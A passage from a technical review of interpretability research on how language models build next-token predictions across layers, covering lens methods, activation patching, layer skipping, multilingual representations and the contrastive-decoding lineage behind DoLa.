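Gupta and colleagues argue that early layers predict very common words because these are the safest guesses when little information is available. Attention has had little chance to bring in context by then, and earlier research places much of the recall of facts in the feed-forward blocks of middle layers.

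### Multiple-choice questions

The researchers next studied how models form particular kinds of answer. Their first case study used four tasks with a fixed set of answers, including MMLU, an exam with options A to D, and SST, in which the model labels a text "positive" or "negative". Each prompt began with four worked examples, so it already contained the possible answers.

In Pythia, the valid options rose to the top ranks in the first half of the layers and then mostly changed places with one another. On MMLU, the leading letter kept switching, with some preference for A in the middle layers. On SST, "positive" led on average until the last layer. The researchers conclude that the model first collects the options and then reasons between them.

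They tested this with activation patching. They took the hidden state at the last position of an SST prompt after a given layer, inserted it at the same layer of an MMLU prompt, and let the remaining layers run. The model still answered with a letter when the state came from an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when it came from beyond a certain layer.

The switch can be observed without the tuned lens, so it provides a check on the lens. Gupta and colleagues predicted that the switch would occur at the first layer where the lens shows the valid options filling all the top ranks (four for MMLU, two for SST). The predicted layer matched the observed one well in three models but was too late in Llama 3 8B, partly because "neutral", which was not an option, stayed near the top on SST.

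The patching experiment shows when the last position becomes committed to one task's answers, but it does not show that the model collects the possible answers before selecting one. A late SST state in which "positive" was already selected would produce the same result as one that contained both labels with neither yet selected.

*Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) used patching to find the layer at which a model fixes its answer to a multiple-choice question. It moved the correct answer from one letter to another and swapped the last position's state between the two versions of the question. In Olmo 7B Instruct, which has 32 layers, patches before layer 24 left the chosen letter unchanged on a simple colour-copying task. From layer 24 on, the patched state determined the letter, so the model fixes its letter late, at about three quarters of its depth. The logit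 lens showed the largest rises in the letter's score only at layers 26 and 29, so a lens can lag behind the layer at which the state begins to determine the answer.

But the model may have picked the winning option before it reaches the last position. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, trained linear probes on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Probes on middle-layer states at the line break after the last option could already predict which option the model would choose. When the researchers shuffled the letters but kept the options in the same order, probes at the line break could still identify the winning option's place in the list, but not its letter, which became readable only in late layers near the point of answering. So in these models, some of what looks like choosing between letters at the last position is probably looking up the letter of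 an option the model has already selected. Gupta and colleagues' lens would not have detected the earlier choice because they applied it only at the last position.

### Facts and parts of speech

The second case study used factual questions from the MQuAKE dataset, whose answers are one to three tokens long. For each token of a correct answer, the researchers recorded the first layer at which the lens ranked it first. One-token answers reached first place at about layer 15 in Pythia and layer 20 in Llama 3 8B, both of which have 32 layers. In both models, the first token of a longer answer reached first place at about layer 25, and later tokens did so at much shallower layers. In Pythia's three-token answers, the three tokens reached first place at about layers 27, 20 and 12.

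Gupta and colleagues suggest that the first token is harder because the model must anticipate the rest of the answer. A simpler explanation is that later tokens can be predicted at earlier layers because the text before them narrows the options. After "New York", the word "City" is easy to predict whether or not the model recalls anything about the Statue of Liberty. The averages also cover different questions. For two-token answers in Pythia, the first-token figure comes from 353 prompts and the second-token figure from 2,085.

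The researchers also examined wrong answers, using another model, Gemini 2.5, to identify answers that stated a false fact and mark where they ended. The second token in two-token answers again needed fewer layers than the first, as did the third token in three-token answers. However, longer answers no longer needed more layers than one-token answers. The drop in depth for later tokens is thus fairly robust, but starting a long answer takes extra layers only when the answer is correct.

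For the third case study, the researchers sorted 100,000 predictions for each model and word class. Determiners such as "the" first became the top prediction at around layer 5 on average in both Pythia and Llama 3 8B. Prepositions and punctuation were also early, but nouns, verbs and adjectives did not reach the top until nearly layer 20. The DoLa paper reports a similar contrast, in which predictions of names and dates still change in the upper layers.

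As a further check, Gupta and colleagues simulated early exit by comparing the top token at each layer with the top token at the final layer. At layer 10, the two were almost twice as likely to match when the final token was a function word or punctuation as when it was a content word. Within a fact, the first token also matched at a later layer than the tokens that followed it.

These checks also use the tuned lens, so they can't rule out an error in the lens. They are also weak for function words. A lens that always ranked "the" first in the early layers would be right every time the final token was "the" and wrong every time it was a noun, so determiners would seem to settle immediately. The results were similar when the researchers recorded the last time a token entered the top ranks instead of the first, but a lens that always guessed "the" would pass that test too.

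The match rates also don't help much in deciding when it is safe to stop early, because they are conditioned on the final token, which an early-exit system doesn't yet know. The system has only the early prediction, and in Pythia's first layer even predictions from the top-ten bucket are wrong about 80% of the time.

### Whether the guess comes from the lens

The same weakness affects the main finding. When a hidden state contains almost no information about the next token, the lens output with the lowest average KL divergence from the model's final output is the average of the final distributions.

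Take two contexts that the lens cannot tell apart, with these invented final probabilities:

| | "the" | "Seattle" | "Toronto" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final output, first context | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Final output, second context | 0.40 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Best lens output for both | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The best available lens always ranks "the" first, although the model never does. Common words are plausible in many contexts and each rare word in only a few, so common words will rank highest whenever the lens has little information to use. This could happen even if no early layer computed anything like a guess. This explanation also fits Gurnee and colleagues' finding that the tuned lens's advantage in early layers came entirely from its constant.

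Gupta and colleagues recognise the risk of a bias towards common words and offer several replies. First, they averaged each token's probability over many prompts. The tuned lens's averages in the early layers matched those of the final layer, so they conclude that the lens does not give common words extra probability. But the averages would also match if the objection were correct. In the table, "the" averages 0.40 under both the lens and the model, and the lens still ranks it first every time. The test rules out inflated average probabilities, but the disputed result is about which tokens rank first.

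Second, they retrained the lens on Pythia and cut the contribution of "the" to the training loss by a factor of 1,000, to about the level of a much rarer token. "The" was still the second most frequent top prediction in the early layers, as it had been with the ordinary lens. This is better evidence because it changes the suspected training signal. However, the other common tokens kept their full weight, and the lens has no separate setting for each token. It shifts the hidden state before the shared unembedding, so a shift that favours "a" and "in" may well favour "the" too.

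Their third reply is that an artefact of training should appear at every layer, because every layer's lens has the same objective. That would be true if the lenses had a fixed preference for common words. It doesn't address the objection that they predict common words only where the state holds little information, which is mostly in the early layers.

The logit lens, which has no training of its own, shows the opposite pattern, with tokens outside the thousand most frequent dominating the early layers. Gupta and colleagues reasonably attribute this to the logit lens failing to decode early states, since near-random output would usually land in that bucket, which contains nearly the whole vocabulary. Still, the common-word pattern depends on using a trained lens. A more direct test would be to train a lens that receives no hidden state and measure how often its top token matches the real lens's.

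*Bigram Subnetworks* (Chang and Bergen, 2025) provides evidence for early guesses that does not depend on a vocabulary lens. To find the smallest part of a model that predicts the next token from the current token alone, Chang and Bergen froze the model and trained a mask that set most of its parameters to zero. In Pythia 1B, 0.17% of the parameters outside the embeddings were enough to track these two-token statistics closely (a correlation of 0.96). The largest share of these parameters was in the first feed-forward block.

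Similar subnetworks can be found in untrained models, though they are less accurate, so finding one proves little. Stronger evidence comes from removing the subnetwork from a trained model, which made the text collapse into repetitions of one frequent token. Removing a random set of the same size had almost no effect. Chang and Bergen also fitted linear maps from each layer's states to the final ones and measured how much rotation the maps involved. In GPT-2 large, the first layer reduced the median rotation from 70.5 to 46.3 degrees. The first layer therefore seems to move the state towards a next-token prediction, but that prediction depends on the current word, as with "Abraham" and "Lincoln", so it is more specific than a general preference for "the".

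Wiegreffe and colleagues found another early default using the logit lens, which isn't trained, so lens training can't explain it. When they labelled the answer options Q, Z, R and X, the hidden states in Olmo 7B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 1.5B first gave high scores to A, B, C and D, and the labels in the prompt overtook them only in late layers.

Models also fall back on common words in their final output. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) reports that the less confident a model is, the closer its output distribution tends to be to plain token frequencies. Certain neurons in the last layer of Pythia 410M help produce this effect. This supports Gupta and colleagues' point that common words are a sensible response to uncertainty, although the pattern they describe appears in the early layers.

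The lens results show that early states contain little usable information about the next token beyond what the current token supplies. They don't show that the model first ranks "the" highest and then changes that ranking. Showing that would require intervening on the supposed early prediction.

### Deleting, swapping and skipping layers

Removing a layer is another way to find out what it does. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted single layers from GPT-2 and Pythia models, letting the residual stream pass straight through, and separately swapped neighbouring layers. The altered models kept 72–95% of the original prediction accuracy without retraining. In the middle of the network, swapping two layers did less harm than deleting one, so the work neighbouring layers do there doesn't depend much on their order.

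The first layer was the main exception. Without it, the models spread their probability thinly over many tokens. Lad and colleagues treat this layer as an extension of the embedding that prepares each token for all the layers above. This explains the result better than the idea that the layer mainly supplies a provisional answer, since later layers change most of those answers anyway. Their interpretation is especially plausible for Pythia, where attention and feed-forward blocks run in parallel, so the first feed-forward block receives only the current token.

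From these and other measurements they propose four overlapping stages:

1. Early layers combine neighbouring tokens into words and names.
2. The next layers build up features of the context, such as facts about a person or the sentiment of a passage.
3. From about halfway, feed-forward neurons that promote particular tokens become more common, and the state moves quickly towards the final prediction.
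4. In the last few layers, neurons that suppress tokens outnumber those that promote them, and the distribution takes its final shape.

In the second stage, probes recover more and more information about the text, but the logit lens shows little progress towards the next token. A prediction trajectory therefore captures little of the important work these layers do. A lens can always extract a most likely word from the state, but "guess" is a poor description of that work.

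Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, tested how much layers depend on one another. They skipped one layer at a time, mainly in the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B, and measured the effect on every later layer. If a later layer normally adds the vector u to the residual stream, and adds u′ after the skip, the effect is

‖u − u′‖ / ‖u‖

A value of 0 means the later layer did not depend on the skipped one, and a value of 1 means the change in its output was as large as the output itself. The researchers took the largest value over all positions and prompts so that averaging would not hide a rare but strong dependence.

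Skipping a layer in the first half changed later layers a great deal. Skipping one in the second half had only a weak effect on later layers, but still substantially changed the prediction for the current token. When the researchers skipped layers only at earlier token positions and measured the effect at later positions, second-half layers had almost no effect, apart from a few at the very top. The second-half layers seem to adjust the current prediction largely independently of one another and to produce little that later tokens use.

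This is good support for the "refine" half of guess-then-refine, and the skipping results don't depend on a lens. The logit lens gives a consistent result, since its KL divergence from the final output starts to fall sharply at about the same depth. The experiments give less support to the "guess" half, because much of what the first half of the model computes is used by later layers and at later positions. Most experiments used only ten maths problems, but the pattern also appeared in the 8B and 405B versions of Llama 3.1. It was weaker in the Qwen 3 models. In Qwen 3 32B, the early layers hardly built on one another, and the model began to combine information from earlier positions only around layer 40.

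### Harder problems and deeper layers

Gupta and colleagues also conclude from their case studies that easier predictions need fewer layers, which they call "complexity-driven depth use." Belrose and colleagues had found something similar in Pythia 12B. For each question, they recorded the layer after which the tuned lens's top answer stopped changing, and the point in training after which the model's own answer stopped changing. Answers that the model learned later in training tended to settle in later layers, with a positive correlation on every task that ranged from 0.16 to 0.66.

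Csordás and colleagues looked for the same relationship and did not find it. They summarised how deep a model's important computation lies in a *depth score*, an average of the layer numbers weighted by each layer's effect e on later positions:

depth score = Σ ℓ·eₗ / Σ eₗ

In a three-layer model with effects of 3, 2 and 1, the score is 10/6 (about 1.7). With the effects reversed, it is 14/6 (about 2.3). Harder problems should score higher if they use the later layers more, but scores stayed flat across the difficulty levels of a maths benchmark and across MQuAKE questions that required different numbers of reasoning steps, with 20 examples at each level. On individual arithmetic problems, the model did not handle later steps in later layers either.

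Both results can be right because they measure different things. Gupta and colleagues record the layer at which the final token becomes readable, and their easy cases are tokens that the nearby text makes predictable. Csordás and colleagues measure how much each layer affects later computation. A token may be readable at layer 5 while the remaining layers run as usual and prepare information for later positions. The evidence therefore supports the claim that predictable tokens become readable sooner, but not the broader claim that a model uses more layers on harder problems.

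The architecture may not cause this fixed use of depth. When Csordás and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on arithmetic alone, later steps did use more layers, but fine-tuning an existing Llama model on the same kind of problem made little difference.

Larger models also seem to stretch the same stages over more layers. Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps to predict the states of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model from those of a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, although this was the only pair they tested. A follow-up, *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025), found that models of different sizes switched from erasing features to strengthening them at a similar relative depth. Results are therefore easier to carry over from one model to another when layer positions are given as fractions of total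 depth instead of layer numbers.

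## When the middle layers and the final output disagree

DoLa assumes that a model's later layers mostly add correct information. Predictions tend to improve with depth, but in some cases a middle layer seems to hold a better answer than the final one, or the same answer in another language. Researchers have intervened on the model to explain some of these cases, but the evidence for others comes mainly from lenses and probes.

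### False examples in the prompt

Models can learn a task from a few labelled examples in the prompt, but they can also learn mistakes from them. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, gave 11 models prompts with up to 40 examples from 14 text-classification datasets. The labels were either all correct or wrong in a consistent way, with each class always given the same wrong label. For example, a prompt might label every positive film review "negative" and vice versa. They used the logit lens to measure accuracy at each layer. To cancel out any general preference for one label, they compared the correct label's probability with its typical value on that dataset.

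The 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J had a final accuracy 28 percentage points lower with 40 false examples in its prompt than with 40 correct ones. Accuracy was similar for both kinds of prompt in the early layers. On all but two datasets, the gap first reached half its final size between layers 13 and 14. After that, accuracy tended to rise with correct examples and fall with false ones. When the examples were false, predictions taken from layer 16 were therefore more accurate than the full model's on all but one dataset. In Llama 2 7B, predictions from layer 19 were more accurate than the full model's on all 14 datasets. Halawi and colleagues call this loss of accuracy in the later layers *overthinking*.

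To find the cause, they set parts of the later layers to zero. These are the average accuracies with false examples, in per cent, with a standard error of about 1.5 points:

| Model | Full model | Late attention heads removed | Late feed-forward blocks removed | Late layers removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 37.4 | 47.6 | 38.0 | 47.7 |
| GPT2-XL | 42.0 | 46.1 | 42.9 | 44.6 |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2 | 44.4 | 44.8 | 46.1 |

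In GPT-J, removing the late attention heads helped as much as removing the late layers entirely, and it lowered performance by only about one point when the examples were correct. The effect was similar but smaller in GPT2-XL. In GPT-NeoX, none of the removals changed the result by more than a standard error, so attention may not explain overthinking in every model.

The researchers then looked for individual heads in GPT-J that copy false labels. They scored each head by where it looks when the model is about to label a new item:

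score = attention to labels of same-class examples − (attention to labels of other classes) / (number of labels − 1)

If there are three labels and the new item is a vegetable, a head that puts 0.6 of its attention on the labels of earlier vegetables and 0.2 on the labels of other items scores 0.6 − 0.2/2 = 0.5. The researchers chose the five highest-scoring heads using one toy dataset, then set their outputs to zero on the 14 real datasets. The gap between accuracy with correct examples and accuracy with false examples shrank by 38.9% on average, while accuracy with correct examples fell by only about one point. Removing five random heads made little difference. On the toy dataset, the five chosen heads also raised the false label's logit by 6.5 more than the correct label's; for random heads, the difference was about zero.

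This is causal evidence that a few heads account for a substantial part of the error, though most of the gap remained. Halawi and colleagues note that setting a head to zero can also push the hidden state outside its normal range, which may hide some of the benefit. The effect also depended on prompt wording, appearing with 10 of 15 prompt formats on one film-review dataset.

Whether the earlier answer is better depends on what the user wants. A user who deliberately swapped the meanings of "positive" and "negative" would prefer the final answer. When the researchers replaced the two labels with "A" and "B", early exit no longer did better than chance, so the middle layers' advantage came from the ordinary meaning of the label words. In a more realistic case, they added an instruction to ignore everything else and output "NONE". With this instruction in the prompt, GPT-NeoX classified texts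 more accurately when it exited at layer 20 than when it ran to the end.

In *In-Context Fixation*, Liu (2026) studied a more extreme prompt, in which all eight examples have the label "cat" and the new item describes a dog. Six models with up to 8 billion parameters answered correctly at most 12% of the time, compared with 51–86% when the labels were balanced. In Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers, the logit lens ranked "dog" above "cat" almost every time at layers 9 to 11, but by layer 14 it never did.

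Liu scored only items whose correct answer was "dog", so a lens that always predicted "dog" at the earlier layers would also score 100% there. The later layers may therefore only appear to overwrite a correct answer. Accuracy with balanced labels also dropped, from about 100% to 49%, as we would expect if a bias toward "dog" faded.

Liu's patching results are stronger evidence. In Pythia-1B, copying the attention outputs of layers 7, 10 and 11 from a balanced prompt raised the probability of "dog" from 0.048 to 0.431, close to the 0.443 the balanced prompt gave. Attention therefore carries the effect of the one-sided labels, in earlier layers as well as late ones. Layer 7 of 16 mattered most in Pythia-1B, and the five most influential layers in Llama-3.2-1B included 7, 9 and 10. In Llama-3.2-1B, the misleading labels were already influencing the computation when the lens showed the right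 answer.

### Counting letters

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* makes a similar claim about counting letters. The researchers tested six base models from the Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3 families, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and their instruction-tuned versions. A typical prompt was "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The correct answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often. The base models were right about a third of the time, no better than guessing. Qwen and Gemma models nearly always answered 1, while Llama models spread their answers about evenly. Larger models and instruction-tuned ones did little better.

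Linear probes nevertheless recovered the count from the hidden states. The researchers trained a separate probe for each letter and tested it on words outside its training data. At the word's last token, the probes were right more than 80% of the time in most layers of every model. At the end of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction, accuracy in Qwen2.5-3B stayed below 80%. The probes also worked on prompts that the model got wrong.

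The probe results support a weaker claim than the researchers' conclusion that the models often compute the correct answer and then fail to output it. A probe trained to count the letter p doesn't have to identify the letter in the question, but the model does. The hidden state may contain enough information about a word's spelling for probes to count any letter, even if the model hasn't counted the one in the question. Halawi and colleagues note that high accuracy with the logit lens, which they use, shows that a state encodes the answer along directions the model uses for its output, unlike high probe accuracy.

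To look for suppression, the researchers used the logit lens to track a probability gap through the layers:

gap = P(the model's final answer) − P(the correct answer)

The test used about 100 prompts that the model answered wrongly. In Qwen2.5-3B, the last layer's attention heads widened the gap by about 9 percentage points, its feed-forward block by about 8, and the previous layer's feed-forward block by about 4. In Llama-3.2-3B, the last feed-forward block added about 7.5 points, which was almost all of the widening.

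These figures show where the wrong answer becomes more probable than the correct one, but not that anything makes the correct one less probable. On prompts the model gets wrong, the gap must end above zero, because the model's answer is by definition the more probable of the two. The gap can also widen while the correct answer becomes more probable. If the wrong answer's probability rises from 0.02 to 0.50 and the correct answer's rises from 0.01 to 0.30, the gap grows from 0.01 to 0.20.

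In activation patching experiments, the researchers changed the word, the letter or both, then restored clean states one component at a time. They found no attention head that specialised in carrying the count to the end of the prompt. Restoring the clean output of one late head in Qwen2.5-3B made the correct answer less likely, by 10–15% on their recovery scale. This is some causal evidence of suppression, but only for one head in one model. The researchers did not test whether disabling the suspected late components would make the models count better. There is therefore only weak evidence that late layers override a finished count, although there is good evidence that the states contain spelling information.

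### English words in the middle layers

The middle layers and the output can also differ in language. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, studied Llama 2, whose training text was about 90% English and 0.13% Chinese. One prompt listed four French words with their Chinese translations, then gave a fifth French word, "fleur", for which the correct next token was "花" ("flower"). They chose Chinese words that, like their English translations, were single tokens, so they could read both probabilities directly at each layer. They avoided the tuned lens because it could learn to turn an English-like state into a Chinese prediction, which would hide this difference.

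In the 80-layer version of Llama 2, neither the English word nor the Chinese word had noticeable probability in layers 1 to 40, and the entropy was about 14 bits, close to the maximum of 15 for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. From layer 41 to layer 70, the entropy was only 1 to 2 bits, and the English word was more probable. The Chinese word overtook it in the last ten layers. The smaller versions followed the same pattern, as did a fill-in-the-blank task entirely in Chinese. When the model only had to repeat a Chinese word, the probabilities of the Chinese and English words rose together.

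One interpretation is that the model works in English and translates at the end. Wendler and colleagues think this is too simple, because the lens sees only part of the state. They measured how closely a state lines up with the vectors that the unembedding holds for each token:

(token energy)² = average squared cosine between the state and the token vectors / average squared cosine among the token vectors

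Token energy stayed at about 20% until layer 70 and then rose to 30%. Much of a middle-layer state therefore points in directions that hardly affect the token scores, and the logit lens cannot detect the information in those directions. Wendler and colleagues suggest that the middle layers represent concepts, together with information such as the target language. The logit lens shows English words because training on mostly English text has placed them closer to the concepts than words from other languages are.

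Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, argue that English has a larger role. They had four models write sentences in Dutch, French, German and Mandarin, and checked whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in the logit-lens readings. For Mandarin, it appeared for 71% of words in Gemma-2-27B and 41% in Aya-23-35B, which was trained on 23 languages. It appeared most often for nouns and verbs. They also added vectors to the hidden states to steer the output towards a topic, and vectors made from English text worked better than those made from text in the output language.

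Steering changes the models' activations directly, so this result doesn't depend on the lens. But English vectors could work better simply because the models were trained on far more English and represent its words more consistently.

Two experiments by Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, support shared concepts. In the first, Llama 2 7B received one prompt asking for "book" to be translated from German into Italian and another asking for "lemon" to be translated from French into Chinese. The researchers copied the last position's state from the first prompt into the second, one layer at a time:

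| Layer of the copied state | Model's answer |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "book" in Italian |

The output language therefore entered this position before the concept did, and the two could vary separately.

In the second experiment, the researchers averaged the states for one word in five languages (German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian) and inserted the average where the model expected a French word. The model translated the word into Chinese better than it did with a state from a single language. Five other models also improved with the average. If each language had its own version of the concept, the average should have been a confusing mixture, so this is strong evidence for a shared representation, at least for simple words. However, it doesn't rule out an English pivot, because averaging would have worked just as well if the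 model had already converted all five words into something like English.

*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) shows that language models can develop features shared across languages without English. A GPT-2 model trained on equal amounts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese had features that responded to several languages. These features were most common in the middle layers, as in models trained mainly on English.

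In some models, though, English has a causal role of its own. In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) studied Gemma 3 4B, a 34-layer model. They copied the last position's state from a prompt with English as its target language into a prompt with another target language. Copying it before layer 15 had almost no effect. By layer 16, it switched much of the output to English, and it worked equally well when the state came from a prompt about a different sentence. The content of the sentence began to transfer only at layer 17. Qian and Scherrer place the choice of a specific non-English language at layer 24, but the evidence for that stage is weaker because their interventions at the last position did not switch the model between closely related languages.

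The most plausible account is that multilingual models share concepts across languages, and that a mostly English training set pulls those concepts towards English. Under either account, a change from "flower" in a middle layer to "花" at the end adds no factual knowledge and doesn't make the prediction truer, because both words express the same content.

### The hard decision layer

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, argue that a model commits to a multiple-choice answer at one fixed depth. They used the logit lens to rank the four option letters at each layer, on 100 questions from each of four datasets. They then averaged the rank of the option that the model finally chose. The *hard decision layer* is the layer at which this average improves most. The results on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, were:

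| Model | Decision layer | Accuracy just before | Accuracy at the layer | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 25 of 36 | 0.26 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18 of 32 | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Mistral 7B | 20 of 32 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Granite 3.3 2B | 32 of 40 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.72 |

The definition picks the layer with the largest improvement, and every model has one, so the evidence for a commitment has to come from how sharp the change is and how little happens afterwards. Qwen fits both criteria well. The average rank of its eventual answer went from 2.42 to 1.01 in one layer, so by then that answer ranked first for nearly every question.

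The other models fit less well. In Llama, the eventual answer still had an average rank of 1.52 at layer 18. An option that is not first ranks between 2 and 4, so the eventual answer was not yet first on somewhere between 17% and 52% of the questions. Accuracy then rose another 17 points. Mistral's accuracy was already well above the chance level of 25% before its decision layer.

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal call the decision layer an architectural property because it stayed in nearly the same place across datasets, numbers of options and a round of fine-tuning. But on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, Llama's decision layer moved from 18 to 23. Accuracy was 0.41 at that layer and only 0.32 at the final output, so the later layers may have made some answers worse, though a difference of nine questions could be chance. The option labels also mattered. When Roman numerals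 replaced letters, Qwen's accuracy rose from 0.57 at the decision layer to 0.77 at the final output, so a net fifth of the questions changed from wrong to right after the model had supposedly committed to an answer.

The fine-tuning result is also weak evidence about architecture, because Csordás and colleagues' results suggest that training from scratch can change how a model uses its depth where fine-tuning does not. *Linguistic Nepotism* (2025) examined another task with a one-digit answer, citing the right document, and found that the predictions of Llama 3.1 8B settled around layers 20 to 22. The two studies define settling differently, but comparing them doesn't support the idea that predictions settle at the same depth for all tasks.

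All of this evidence comes from the lens, but Qian and Scherrer tested causation by patching. They chose reading-comprehension questions that Gemma 3 4B answered correctly in one language and wrongly in another, and copied the last position's state from the successful prompt into the failing one. Accuracy was 0.22 with patching at layer 16 and 0.71 at layer 17. Copying states from a different question gave only 0.26, about chance. In this model, then, information that determines the answer reaches the last position quite suddenly.

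The model may have selected an option earlier and only be looking up its letter at that point, as Wong and colleagues' probes suggest.

### What subtracting an earlier prediction would favour

A method that subtracts an earlier prediction from the final one favours tokens whose probability has risen between the two layers. The effect depends on what caused the rise. These invented figures illustrate two of the cases above:

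| Case | Token | Middle layer | Final layer | Final ÷ middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False examples | "positive" (correct) | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| False examples | "negative" (copied from the examples) | 0.40 | 0.55 | 1.38 |
| Translating "fleur" | "flower" | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Translating "fleur" | "花" (correct) | 0.05 | 0.80 | 16 |

In the first case, subtraction would strengthen the copied error. In the second, it would strongly favour the right token because of the token's language, not because the model had recalled a fact. The size of the rise doesn't distinguish these cases from one in which the later layers supply a missing fact.

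Using the middle layer's prediction instead is not a general solution. With correct examples in the prompt, GPT-J's score fell by about 1.5 points when Halawi and colleagues removed its late layers. Stopping Llama 3.1 8B at its decision layer would lower its CommonsenseQA score by 17 points.

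## How DoLa works

DoLa subtracts a weaker prediction from a stronger one, an operation it borrows from a 2022 method that compares a large model with a small one. Another team had tried the same subtraction between two layers of a single model four months before DoLa appeared. Neither earlier method was designed to improve factual accuracy.

### Subtracting a small model's prediction

*Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) aims to stop language models from repeating themselves. When GPT-2 XL searched for the most probable text, 71% of the four-token sequences it produced were repeats. Sampling avoids these loops, but the text tends to wander off topic. The paper observes that these faults are worse in small models than in large ones. When a small and a large model both rank a repetitive word first, the large model often gives it a lower probability, which leaves some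 for better words.

They call the large model the expert and the small one the amateur. Each candidate token x gets a *contrast score*:

contrast score(x) = log (expert probability of x / amateur probability of x)

In one example, the expert was OPT-13B and the amateur was OPT-125M, which is about a hundred times smaller. The expert gave much of its probability to "Hawaii" and "Honolulu", which had already appeared in the text, and only 0.1 to "1961", which was correct. "1961" had a much higher contrast score than the two place names, so the method chose it.

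Used alone, the score fails in two opposite ways. It can be too high for an implausible token, because the ratio of two tiny probabilities can be enormous. In the same example, the expert gave the nonsensical token "NetMessage" a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁹ and the amateur gave it 8 × 10⁻¹⁴, a ratio of nearly 40,000, which put it far ahead of "1961". The score can also be too low for a good token, because if both models correctly assign it a probability near one, their ratio is close to one and the score is close to zero. After "unic", both models gave about 0.99 to "orn", which completes "unicorn", so its score was only 0.0006, lower than those of bad continuations.

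Li and colleagues therefore add a *plausibility constraint*. A token stays in the running only if

expert probability of x ≥ 0.1 × expert probability of the top token

This constraint removes "NetMessage". After "unic", it leaves "orn" as the only candidate, so "orn" is chosen regardless of its score. Without the constraint, the method's score on MAUVE, which measures how closely generated text resembles human text, fell from 0.92 to 0.01.

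A useful amateur has to share the expert's faults but not its best answers. Within the GPT-2 family, a bigger size gap between expert and amateur gave better text. But an extremely weak amateur, which predicts each token from the two before it, lowered the MAUVE score to 0.73 because its mistakes differed from the expert's. Subtracting an amateur that gives every token the same probability leaves the expert's ranking unchanged. In summarisation, where the small model's preferred outputs were also good, subtracting its prediction did worse than subtracting a uniform one.

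With suitable amateur models, human raters preferred the results for coherence 2.6 times as often as text from nucleus sampling, a standard method that picks only from the most probable tokens. *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2023) later reported gains on maths word problems, but no consistent gain when the model answered without writing out its reasoning.

### Subtracting an earlier layer's prediction

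Contrastive decoding requires a second model with the same vocabulary, and not every model family includes a very small model. In *The Benefits of Bad Advice*, Gera, Friedman and colleagues (2023) instead used a middle layer of the expert as the amateur. They worked mainly with GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, and subtracted the prediction of layer 12. To decode the intermediate states, they froze the model and trained a separate output matrix for every second layer.

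Their method, *autocontrastive decoding*, also treats implausible tokens differently. Li and colleagues rule them out completely. Gera and colleagues let them keep their original probabilities and redistribute only the probability that the plausible tokens hold between them:

new probability of x = softmax(contrast score)(x) × total final-layer probability of the plausible tokens

With greedy decoding on Wikipedia passages, the diversity score, which falls when text is repetitive, rose from 0.21 to 0.75. Coherence with the prompt rose slightly, from 0.59 to 0.63. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can use the broader context of a passage, accuracy rose from 43% to 55%. GPT-2 XL, with four times as many parameters, scored 51%. However, perplexity on general text did not improve.

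Gera and colleagues suggest that if successive layers move a prediction in a consistent direction, contrasting two of them extends that movement, perhaps towards what a deeper model would have predicted. This interpretation assumes that the movement is an improvement, but the false-example prompts in the previous section show late movement towards a wrong answer. Gera and colleagues also note anecdotally that their method can increase hallucination (false or made-up content).

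### The argument behind DoLa

Chuang and colleagues, at MIT and Microsoft, put nearly the same operation to work against hallucination in September 2023. They suggest that next-word training may leave a model with some probability on sentences that contradict facts in its training data, because it learns surface patterns as well as facts. The right answer can then be among the model's candidates and still lose to a more familiar phrase. DoLa is meant to tip the balance without retraining and without looking anything up. Its argument has four premises:

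1. The later layers add factual knowledge to the prediction.
2. Some earlier layer holds a prediction that is plausible but less factual.
3. The layer whose prediction has the largest JSD from the final one is a suitable choice for that earlier layer.
4. Subtracting its log probabilities from the final ones brings out the fact.

The DoLa paper uses the capital of Washington State as an example. "Seattle" has a high probability at every layer, presumably because a well-known city fits the sentence. The probability of "Olympia", the correct answer, starts low and rises in the upper layers. The final layer alone might still favour "Seattle", but the probability of "Olympia" has increased far more.

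Chuang and colleagues support the first premise with research that found parts of speech represented in early layers and meaning in later ones, and "knowledge neurons" in the topmost layers of BERT. This is indirect evidence about models that predict the next word, because BERT fills in blanks. Next-word models seem to do much of their factual recall in the middle layers, though a recalled fact may not affect the prediction until some layers later. Gupta and colleagues' lens readings fit the premise better, since the first token of a longer answer became the top prediction only in the later layers.

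### Evidence from names and function words

Chuang and colleagues' own evidence comes from LLaMA-7B, which has 32 layers. They asked the model who was the first Nigerian to win the Nobel Prize and in which year, and it correctly answered Wole Soyinka and 1986. For each token of the answer, they measured the JSD between the final prediction and the prediction at every even-numbered layer.

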